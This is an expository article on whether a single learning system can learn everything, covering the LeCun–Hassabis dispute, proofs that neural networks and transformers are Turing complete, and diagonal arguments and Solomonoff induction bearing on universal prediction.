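# Can one learning system learn everything? Universal learners, learned algorithms and generalisation in reinforcement learning

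## What a universal learner would have to do

In machine learning theory, a learner is a procedure that takes in data or experience and returns predictions, a function or a way of acting. A universal learner would succeed on every problem in some very broad class, such as every sequence of numbers that a computer program can generate. Theorists have asked since the 1960s whether such a learner can exist, and the answer depends heavily on how they define success and which problems they include. Engineers have built systems that learn many tasks with one method, often reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Experiments are needed to determine how well these systems handle new tasks.

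### The exchange of December 2025

In December 2025 two prominent researchers argued in public over whether any intelligence is general. One of them, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was then leaving Meta, gave an interview to the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December as *EP20* (2025). The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that he said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He gave the example of chess, where machines beat people because strong play requires searching a tree of possible moves and the brain lacks the speed and memory for that search.

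Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from, and he accepted the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems) as a constraint of that kind. But he argued that in theory, in the "Turing Machine sense", a general architecture can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He counted both brains and foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and put to many uses) as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

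LeCun and three co-authors replied at more length in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). Following Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, they define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. In their reading, Hassabis defines general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They deny that humans have either. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and add that if it were, finite memory, time and attention would still limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

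The two men are closer on machines than the tone suggests. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains; he objects to the word "general". Hassabis, for his part, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. What remains between them is a disagreement about what a learning system could do in principle, and it runs together five separate claims:

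- a system can run any algorithm;
- it can learn any algorithm from data;
- it can learn to act well in any environment;
- one training method works on many tasks;
- one trained agent handles tasks it has not seen.

Sorting a list of numbers and playing chess are enough to tell these apart.

### Running any algorithm

An algorithm is a finite sequence of exact steps that turns an input into an output. One algorithm for sorting a list of numbers goes through the list from left to right, compares each number with the next one, swaps the two if they are in the wrong order, and repeats this until a full pass needs no swaps.

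In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea of a mechanical procedure precise with an imaginary machine. It has an endless tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up its internal state and the symbol under the head in the table, which determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Although the machine is simple, nobody has found a mechanical procedure that no Turing machine can carry out, and "computable" has come to mean computable by such a machine.

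A Turing machine with a rule table for sorting can only sort. Turing showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it step by step. An ordinary laptop is also a universal machine, except that its memory is finite. Computational universality is the ability to run any program, given enough time and memory. Even machines with only a few states and symbols can have this property.

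Some well-defined problems are not computable, so no universal machine can solve them. One example is the halting problem, the problem of determining from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no algorithm gets this right in every case. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never.

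A new laptop can run any sorting algorithm, but its universality doesn't provide one, so it cannot sort until somebody supplies the program. People are in a similar position with chess. Someone with pencil, paper and unlimited time could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play the same moves as the program. Under a time limit, the same person loses to what LeCun, talking to Manyika, called a $30 gadget.

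### Learning an algorithm from data

Suppose now that a learner gets no program, only thousands of jumbled lists, each paired with its sorted version. These pairs are the training data. The test data are lists the learner has not seen, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its scores on the training data and the test data. A learner that only stores the training pairs in a table will score perfectly in training but fail on new lists.

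The swapping procedure above also scores perfectly in training, and so do any number of others, such as one that sorts lists of up to twenty numbers and returns longer lists unchanged. If every training list has at most twenty numbers, the examples cannot distinguish this procedure from one that sorts lists of any length. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the general point that logic alone does not force any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. The learner therefore has to rely on its inductive bias, the assumptions by which it prefers some answers to others that fit the data equally well.

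Their own example is smaller and sharper. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It has turned 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What will it do with 0? Most people would guess that the function returns its input, f(x) = x, and answer 0. But the function

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder, fits all three observations just as well, because the product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11. It turns 0 into 9. Anyone who prefers the first function does so because it seems simpler, and that preference was there before the data.

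One way to define "simpler" precisely is by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. A learner can use this measure to prefer shorter programs among all those that fit its data.

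This measure has two difficulties. First, it depends on the computer. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with ways of specifying the text of *Hamlet*: the whole play written out, a compressed file for a reader with the software to unpack it, a one-line command for a computer with internet access, or the words "Text of Hamlet" for somebody who knows the play by heart. Between any two universal computers, the difference is at most the length of a program that makes one imitate the other. That limit is fixed, but it can be large. Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that any preference amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some chosen language. Second, because of the halting problem, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every object. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to try every shorter candidate, and some of those keep running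 with no sign of whether they will ever stop.

To learn any algorithm from data, a learner would have to do for every computable function what the example requires for sorting, which is to settle, after enough examples, on a program that is also correct on unseen inputs. The laptop can run all of these programs, but whether any procedure can find them all is a separate question, as is how much time, memory and data that would take. LeCun and Hassabis partly address different questions here, so both of their statements could be true. LeCun told Manyika that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks *efficiently*, while Hassabis wrote about what a system can learn given *enough* time, memory and data.

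### Learning to act

A chess player's moves affect what comes next, unlike the learner's answers in the sorting exercise. Reinforcement learning deals with problems of this kind. The learner, called an agent, receives an observation, such as the position on the board, and chooses an action, such as a move. The environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, returns a new observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number that might be 1 for a won game and 0 at every other point. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

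The reward in chess comes late, often after forty moves or more, and the agent can't tell from it which moves led to the result. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes reinforcement learning as assigning credit backwards to those moves. The agent keeps a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given position. If the agent rated a position highly and then lost, it lowers that estimate. Over many games the estimates improve, and so does the agent's choice of moves.

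A system that can learn from examples may still fail to act well in an environment where its own choices decide what data it gets. A player who never tries an opening, for example, never finds out whether it works. Mistakes can also be permanent. A robot that has to put glass bottles in order of weight, and find out by trial how hard to grip them, will break some even if it has already learned a flawless sorting algorithm from lists of numbers. To act well in *any* environment, a learner would have to cope with every computable arrangement of observations and rewards, including those in which one early error rules out all later reward. Legg and Hutter's concept of universal intelligence concerns this ability. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as a goal for the field, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across such a vast set of tasks.

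### One method and one trained agent

The two remaining claims are about particular collections of tasks, so experiments can test them directly. One claim keeps the training method the same across tasks, and the other keeps the trained agent the same. A training method is the learning procedure with its settings. A trained agent is the particular set of weights that training produces, where weights are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used one training method for chess, shogi and Go but produced a separate network for each game. The chess network cannot play Go. The method's success on three games is therefore no evidence that any one of the networks could learn a fourth, and a network's failure at a fourth game would not show that the method could not learn it.

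A trained agent has to handle unseen tasks with what it already has. Success is more impressive the more the new tasks differ from the old ones. A network that learned to sort from lists of twenty numbers might be tested on other lists of twenty, then on lists of a thousand, then on sorting from largest to smallest, then on playing chess. People call success at any of these generalisation, although the first is an ordinary test and success at the last would be astonishing.

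This ability does not require computational universality either. Keeping your right hand on the wall will take you from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect, and it requires almost no memory. A machine that could follow only this rule would solve endless new mazes, but it would not be computationally universal, since it could not sort even three numbers.

### Which claims the two sides support

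Hassabis argues that because brains and foundation models are approximate Turing machines, such an architecture can learn anything computable. But the premise is only about running algorithms, which a system can do without being able to learn them. The empty laptop satisfies the premise and learns nothing. He could reply that a brain, unlike the laptop, has a built-in learning mechanism. That is true, but the argument then depends on the mechanism, and how much it can learn has to be shown separately. His remarks about the invention of chess and the 747 offer a different kind of evidence. In these examples, one kind of system, shaped by one way of life, manages tasks far outside it. This supports a claim about unseen tasks but leaves open how far the ability extends beyond human pursuits.

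The opposing argument from chess has a similar gap. Goldfeder and colleagues stress that Magnus Carlsen loses to cheap software. This shows how far human performance falls below what is possible, but not that there are algorithms people cannot learn, since people wrote the software. Goldfeder and colleagues draw the same distinction between performance and learning when they sort definitions of general intelligence by whether a system must do tasks out of the box or learn to do them. They also sort the definitions by whether the tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They favour learning, and propose judging a system by how quickly it picks up useful new skills.

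They also argue from limited resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so a specialist will beat it. This holds if work on one task does not help with any other. They acknowledge that practice at one task can help with others when the tasks share structure, but add that tasks may also compete for a network's capacity, so that learning one worsens performance on another. How much structure useful tasks share has to be measured.

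Their remaining argument is that the space of possible functions is so vast that humans can represent only an infinitesimal part of it. This does not show that human intelligence is narrower than some other kind, because every finite machine also misses nearly all of that space. Almost all of those functions are also patternless, with no description much shorter than a full table of their values, and few people would ever want to compute one. LeCun himself told Manyika that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random.

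## Whether a neural network can run any algorithm

A Turing machine needs a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. A large enough neural network can implement the table, because it can reproduce any finite list of inputs and outputs. The tape is harder to implement because a network has a fixed number of parts. Theorists have found several places to store the tape's contents, and the assumptions behind each proof of computational universality depend mostly on which one it uses.

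### A tape in the digits of a number

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers can have unlimited digits.

Splitting a Turing machine's tape at the head gives two stacks, which are lists accessible only from the top. A single number can store a stack of bits. For example, 0.1011 stores the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, from the top down. Dividing by ten and adding 0.1 puts another 1 on top, which gives 0.11011. Multiplying by ten and dropping the whole-number part removes it. Siegelmann and Sontag used a different number base but similar arithmetic, which a network can do. When the head moves one cell, the network moves a bit from one stack to the other.

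This requires very precise numbers. According to the comparison of earlier proofs in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits in the network's state has to grow in proportion to the tape, so a million cells need numbers with about a million digits. Networks in everyday use store each number in 32 bits or fewer, so rounding would erase all but the first few cells. Stephen Chung and Siegelmann showed in 2021 that limited precision is enough if the network can add neurons as it runs, but then its size is no longer fixed.

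### What a transformer computes in one pass

The transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from the positions before it (attention), then runs a small network on the result. A forward pass runs through all the layers once and produces the next token at the final position. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the input, so a forward pass cannot do a calculation whose number of successive steps grows with the input.

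Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier result that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size, including circuits with gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The result allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is about twenty bits for a million tokens. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) defends this setting as realistic because, with fewer bits, a network cannot represent a token's position in the text.

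Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out some quite simple tasks, though nobody has proved it. One example is following a long list of swaps among five cups in a row and giving their final order, which a child can do with real cups. If the standard conjectures hold, no transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length, whatever its weights. The same is true of deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another.

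### The parity of a long string of bits

Parity is a borderline case because whether a neural network can compute it depends on the assumptions. The task is to determine whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. The string 10110100 has four ones, so its parity is even.

In a single pass, attention can average the bits. With a thousand bits, 500 ones give an average of 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501, but the two strings have opposite parity. With a million bits, the difference shrinks to one millionth. If the precision is fixed, computing parity in a single pass is impossible for long strings. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with constant precision stays inside AC⁰, the class of fixed-depth circuits without majority gates, and mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that parity is outside this class. If the precision can grow with the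 logarithm of the length, suitable weights exist, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes.

Even then the answer hangs by a thread. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved a limit on how far the output of a transformer with L layers can move when one token changes somewhere before the end of an input of length n:

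change in output ≤ C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

Here C is a constant that depends only on the network. Flipping one bit always reverses the parity but changes the output by at most this amount. For a two-layer network, this limit falls by a factor of 500 as the string grows from a thousand bits to a million. If the output must favour the right answer by a fixed margin, the network will therefore fail once the string is long enough.

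Now suppose the network writes whether the running total is odd or even, one token per bit. For 10110100 it writes odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, even, even, and the last token is the answer. The rule for each token has four cases: a 0 keeps odd as odd and even as even, and a 1 changes odd to even and even to odd. Each step needs only the previous token and the next bit, however long the string is.

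The network still has to find that next bit among all the others, and the limit above applies to this search too. Qiao and colleagues therefore prove that a single fixed transformer that must keep a fixed margin fails on long enough inputs, even with written steps. Their proof relies on ordinary softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, so any one position counts for less as the text grows. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised attention that can put all its weight on one position. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) keep softmax but multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the length, which sharpens the attention as the text gets longer. In their formal model, parity can be expressed with written steps, and earlier work had shown that it cannot be expressed without them. They and Qiao and colleagues reach opposite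 conclusions about softmax transformers partly because Jiang, Hahn and colleagues let the attention sharpen.

### A tape made of written steps

Intermediate tokens like these, known as a chain of thought, can do far more than keep a total. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković gave the first proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and Merrill and Sabharwal adapted it to the type of transformer that language models use. Each token records one step of the machine, giving the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The network doesn't store the tape itself, so it has to work out the symbol under the head from these tokens. It adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then finds the latest step at which the head was on the same cell and reads what the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, the network takes the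 symbol from the input.

A transformer that writes t tokens can in this way carry out t steps of a Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal work out what different allowances buy, for an input of length n:

- With a number of steps proportional to log n, the transformer can solve only problems that an ordinary algorithm could solve with very little memory, also proportional to log n. They found no concrete problem for which so few steps help.
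- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can simulate every finite-state machine, which covers the five cups.
- With any polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists treat as efficiently solvable.

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical. Their constructions also need two small changes to the standard architecture, besides idealised attention. Pérez and co-authors needed a stronger assumption, exact arithmetic with no limit on the number of digits.

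### A language model as a universal machine

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, and the theorists choose them by hand. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead used a language model as its developer had released it, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and changed nothing in its weights. They started from a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods had designed, and converted it into 2,027 rewriting rules. Each rule gives a pair of symbols and the symbol or symbols to write in response. The system then repeats four steps:

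1. It gives the model a prompt that contains all the rules, followed by the first two symbols of a working text.
2. The model finds the rule for this pair and outputs the response, usually one symbol and occasionally two.
3. The system adds the response to the end of the working text.
4. It moves one place along the text, so that the old first symbol drops out and the next pair comes up.

The prompt programs a chat model to behave as this machine. The rules, as the model applies them, act as the processor, and the growing text is the tape. To run a particular algorithm, such as sorting, a user encodes it in the starting text together with its data, as with Turing's universal machine.

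Because the system reads from the front and writes at the back, the text works like a loop. Each symbol records the contents of one cell of the simulated tape, whether the head is there and, if so, its state. A rule reads two adjacent symbols but rewrites only the first, so information passes easily to the left. To reach the neighbour on the right, a marker has to travel left almost all the way round the loop, and other markers are needed to track when it arrives. For a loop of n symbols, moving the simulated head one step left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one step right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls for a step left and 980,400 for a step right.

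This way of computing is too slow to be practical. Schuurmans and colleagues checked, with all randomness switched off, that the model gives the correct response to every one of the 2,027 pairs. The model only ever receives the rules and one such pair, so this finite check covers runs of any length, as long as the same prompt always produces the same answer. Sixteen of the rules write two symbols, which lengthens the text when the simulated head runs off its end. Without these rules the text would keep its original length, and some algorithms need more room than that.

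### Fixed size and fixed precision

A released language model has fixed numerical precision and a fixed context window, the longest stretch of text it can take in at once. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most universality proofs let one or both grow with the input. They argue that these proofs describe a family of ever larger models and do not show that any single model is universal.

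Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, had already removed part of the problem. Their transformer has fixed precision, a fixed number of weights and a single layer, and only its window grows. The window acts as the same kind of loop as in the Gemini experiment. At each step the network reads the oldest and newest tokens in the window and writes the next one. They prove that a window of length s (at least as long as the input) gives such transformers exactly the power of Turing machines whose tape is proportional to s. The window therefore needs to grow only with the memory an algorithm uses, not with its running time, which for many algorithms is vastly greater. A longer window does require changing how the network encodes positions, according to an explicit formula. Cui and colleagues count this as a family of models too, though it is a mild case because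 the rest of the network stays the same.

If the window is fixed as well, what the system can compute depends on how it handles text that no longer fits. Cui and colleagues compare several methods. Some coding assistants summarise the older text and continue from the summary. A system that does only this has constant memory, however long it runs, and cannot even check whether two long strings are identical. If the system appends each new token to a stored text and slides the window along it, its memory is proportional to the input. If it can also read and write an outside store freely, it can simulate any Turing machine. Qiao and colleagues similarly find that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, partly because rounding makes its position encoding repeat, but an agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools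 can.

### The objection from finite memory

No physical system has an endless tape, so strictly speaking none is a Turing machine. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has about eight billion bits, so it has at most 2 to the power of eight billion configurations. If it runs for long enough without outside input, it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration. In principle, the halting problem can therefore be solved for such a machine by running it until it stops or repeats a configuration. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a version of this objection against the idea that the brain is a Turing machine.

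The usual reply is that the same holds for every computer, and people still find it useful to call a laptop universal. This reply is right because a Turing machine has used only a finite stretch of tape at any moment. Schuurmans and colleagues describe the standard way to simulate one, which starts with enough cells for the input and adds another whenever the head reaches the end. Universality therefore requires memory that can be extended while the rules stay the same. A laptop meets this condition if somebody keeps supplying discs, and so does a person with a pencil and a supply of paper. The Gemini system meets it because the working text is outside the model.

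The reply is weaker for some networks than for others. In Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, storing more tape requires finer distinctions between the values of the same few neurons. Noise limits how fine those distinctions can be in a physical neuron or circuit, so extending the memory would require building more precise neurons. The construction is mathematically sound, but it gives little reason to think that a real recurrent network, or a brain without paper, is close to universal.

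### Why universality is a weak property

Very simple systems can be universal. In a row of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, the complete rule is a table of eight lines. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that one such table, Rule 110, is universal. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a 4-gram model, which is a table of short runs of symbols, can replace the language model in their own system. 4-gram models are far older than neural language models. Schuurmans and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal before any training, and that training on text only makes its behaviour intelligible to people. If the conjecture is even plausible, universality can hardly explain why a trained model is more capable than an untrained one.

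A system can also easily get universality from outside its neural network. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is universal whatever its transformer does, because Python is already universal. This makes universality results about agents with tools somewhat less interesting.

In every case above, people supplied the program. Neary and Woods designed the 15-state machine, and Schuurmans and colleagues converted it into rules and experimented until they had a prompt that worked. In the proofs about transformers, the theorists either set the weights by hand to match a known machine or, as Li and Wang suggest, put a description of the machine in the prompt. Hassabis's argument requires that training can discover such programs, and these proofs don't show whether it can.

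## Why no program can learn to predict every computable sequence

Predicting a sequence of bits is a simple test of Hassabis's claim that a general architecture can learn anything computable, because the learner only has to guess each bit from the ones before it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked out how long a program must be to learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity.

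### The prediction problem

An endless sequence of zeros and ones is computable if some program writes it out bit by bit. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, including the empty one, and always returns a guess at the next bit. Legg places no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, so that every guess is right from some point on, though nobody has to know when that point has come.

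This lenient standard goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages. Gold's learner receives information about an unknown language piece by piece and names a grammar after each piece. It identifies the language "in the limit" if it eventually settles on one correct grammar. J. M. Barzdin later applied the idea to guessing the next value of a sequence. Sequence prediction also covers learning a yes-or-no function from examples, since the function's values for 1, 2, 3 and so on form a sequence of bits.

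It is easy to find a predictor for any one computable sequence, but difficult to find a single predictor that learns them all. A predictor for one sequence can count the bits it has received, then run the program that generates the sequence to get the next bit. A predictor can even learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, the program that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that is eventually all zeros, even if a million random bits come first.

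### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Consider a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far and returns 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, always make the next bit the opposite of its guess:

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The resulting sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but the predictor gets every term wrong, while guessing by coin toss would get about half of them right.

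The same recipe works for any predictor p:

x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

If a predictor p is a program that always returns an answer, another program can run p on the bits so far, write down the opposite of the predicted bit, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, and p is wrong about every bit of it. Since this works for any such predictor, none can learn every computable sequence. A proof like this, which builds a sequence to contradict a given predictor at every step, is called a diagonal argument.

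One repair for the majority rule is to add an exception that predicts continued alternation whenever there are at least two bits and they have alternated so far. The repaired predictor learns 1, 0, 1, 0, but the recipe now produces 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which alternates from the fifth bit onwards. The two zeros in a row near the start prevent the exception from applying again. A further exception could deal with this sequence, but the recipe would then produce another that the predictor fails to learn.

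Predictors that toss coins or give probabilities also fail on some computable sequence. Legg makes each bit of the sequence the one the predictor is less likely to guess. A program can estimate the probabilities as closely as necessary by simulating the predictor. For example, after z zeros in n bits, Laplace's rule of succession gives another zero a probability of (z + 1)/(n + 2). If the sequence takes a 1 whenever the two bits are equally likely, it is again 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule gives the actual bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, never more than 1/2.

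### Putnam's argument and human scientists

Putnam was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took this to be a design for a universal learning machine. Putnam found the idea incredible, because it would mean that "science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He set two conditions for such a machine. If the data follow a computable pattern, the degree of confirmation it gives the next instance must at some point rise above one half and stay there. The machine must also be computable, since nobody could follow an uncomputable method. The diagonal argument proves that no machine meets both conditions.

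He thought real scientists had a better method. They propose hypotheses over time, and at each moment they use the earliest proposal that agrees with all the data so far. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually adopt it and keep it, because every false hypothesis proposed before it will at some point conflict with the data.

Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Kevin Kelly and co-authors, finds this comparison unfair. Putnam's scientists can learn every computable pattern only if their proposals eventually include all of them. No program can generate such a stream of proposals, because that program and the scientists' rule for choosing would together make a computable predictor, which the diagonal argument would defeat. The scientists therefore need an outside source of hypotheses, and a fair comparison would allow Carnap's machine to use one too.

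Kelly and co-authors also distinguish a particular method from an architecture, which is a recipe for building methods. An architecture can be universal in the sense that, for each computable pattern, some method built on it would learn that pattern. Hassabis wrote of a general architecture, so his claim can be true in this sense. But someone then has to choose the right method for the data, and no program can choose correctly for every computable sequence, because that program and the architecture together would be a single predictor that learns them all.

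### How long a powerful predictor has to be

The diagonal argument would matter less if a simple predictor failed only on very complex sequences. Legg proved that it always fails on a simple one too. Let K(p) be the program length (Kolmogorov complexity) of a predictor p, and K(ω) that of the sequence ω that defeats it. A program that generates ω needs only p and some fixed instructions for running p and reversing its answers. If these instructions take c bits, then

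K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

with the same c for every predictor.

Now suppose that p learns every sequence of program length up to n. The sequence that defeats p is not among them, so K(ω) is greater than n. Since K(ω) is also at most K(p) + c, it follows that

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by million-bit programs must therefore be about a million bits long, however much time and data it has.

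Legg also constructed a predictor of roughly this length. It stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that write endless sequences. After k bits of data, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each written k + 1 bits. Among those h programs, it picks the first, in a fixed order, whose first k bits match the data, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs write k + 1 bits, and those whose sequences differ from the data no longer match, so the mistakes stop. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 1 bits, plus an overhead that grows with log n.

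A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, so length is no great obstacle for moderate n. The obstacle is finding h, because the halting problem prevents any algorithm from computing it for every n, and it cannot be learned from the data either. The predictor has to contain this information from the start.

Some individual sequences require a long predictor. For any n, Legg constructs a sequence with a program length of about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He combines all the shorter predictors into one, which at each step uses the prediction of the component with the fewest mistakes so far. He then chooses the sequence so that this prediction is always wrong. Each step therefore adds a mistake to the component that had the fewest. Since there are finitely many components, every component's mistake count grows without limit, and none of them learns the sequence.

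### Predictors that no proof can identify

Legg also proved a limit on what can be proved about such predictors. If a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of program length up to n", then it cannot prove any of them once n exceeds some value, although infinitely many of them are true.

The proof uses a program that searches through all possible proofs in order. When it finds one that establishes the statement for the chosen n and some predictor p, it outputs p and stops. The search program is short because its instructions are the same for every n, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or twenty bits when n is a million. If the search succeeded, this short program would produce p, so the program length of p would be small. But a predictor that learns every sequence up to n needs about n bits,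 which for large n is more than the length of the search program, so the search can never succeed.

The argument has the same structure as Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal computer. He concludes that beyond some point, researchers have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. This conclusion goes a little further than Legg's theorem, which rules out only proofs that a particular predictor learns every sequence generated by programs up to a high length. Researchers could still find such a predictor without a proof, and they can prove guarantees for narrower classes of sequences.

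Caro (2021) proved in *Undecidability of Learnability* that no algorithm can determine, for every computable class of yes-or-no functions, whether the class can be learned from random examples. He also proved that some classes are learnable even though a given formal system cannot prove it. In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues had shown that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether a more abstract learning problem is learnable.

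### A weighted mixture of all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that does learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains it by starting from a general way of combining predictors. Each program i gets a prior weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. If program i gives a string x the probability μᵢ(x), the mixture gives it

ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) μᵢ(x).

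The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. In effect, after each bit, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the bit, then rescales the weights. Solomonoff's own weights favour short programs, because each additional bit of length halves the weight.

A mixture of three programs shows how this works. One writes only ones and has weight 1/2. Another repeats 1, 0 and a third repeats 1, 0, 0, and each of these has weight 1/4. If the data are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, all three programs predict the first 1, so the mixture gives it probability 1. The mixture gives probability 1/2 to the 0 that follows, and the program that writes only ones drops out. The other two now have equal weight and predict different third bits, so the mixture gives the correct bit probability 1/2. After that, only the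 correct program is left, and the mixture predicts every later bit with probability 1.

The usual score for such predictions is the logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, and 1 bit for a probability of 1/2. In the example, the mixture's total loss is 2 bits and the right program's is 0, so the difference, called the regret, is 2 bits. This equals −log₂(1/4), where 1/4 was the right program's prior weight.

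In general the regret cannot be larger than that. The sum for ξ(x) includes the term w(i)μᵢ(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The left side is the mixture's total loss on x, and the first term on the right is the total loss of program i. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) shows that, with Solomonoff's weights, the regret is less than the length in bits of the shortest code for that program on the chosen universal computer. If this code is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by less than 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. For comparison, a predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half loses 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps.

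The regret bound and the diagonal argument together prove that the mixture is incomputable. If it were computable, a program could always output whichever bit the mixture gives a probability of at most one half, and the mixture would lose at least 1 bit at every step. But that program would itself be part of the mixture, with a positive weight and no losses of its own, so the mixture's total loss would also have to stay below a fixed number, which is a contradiction.

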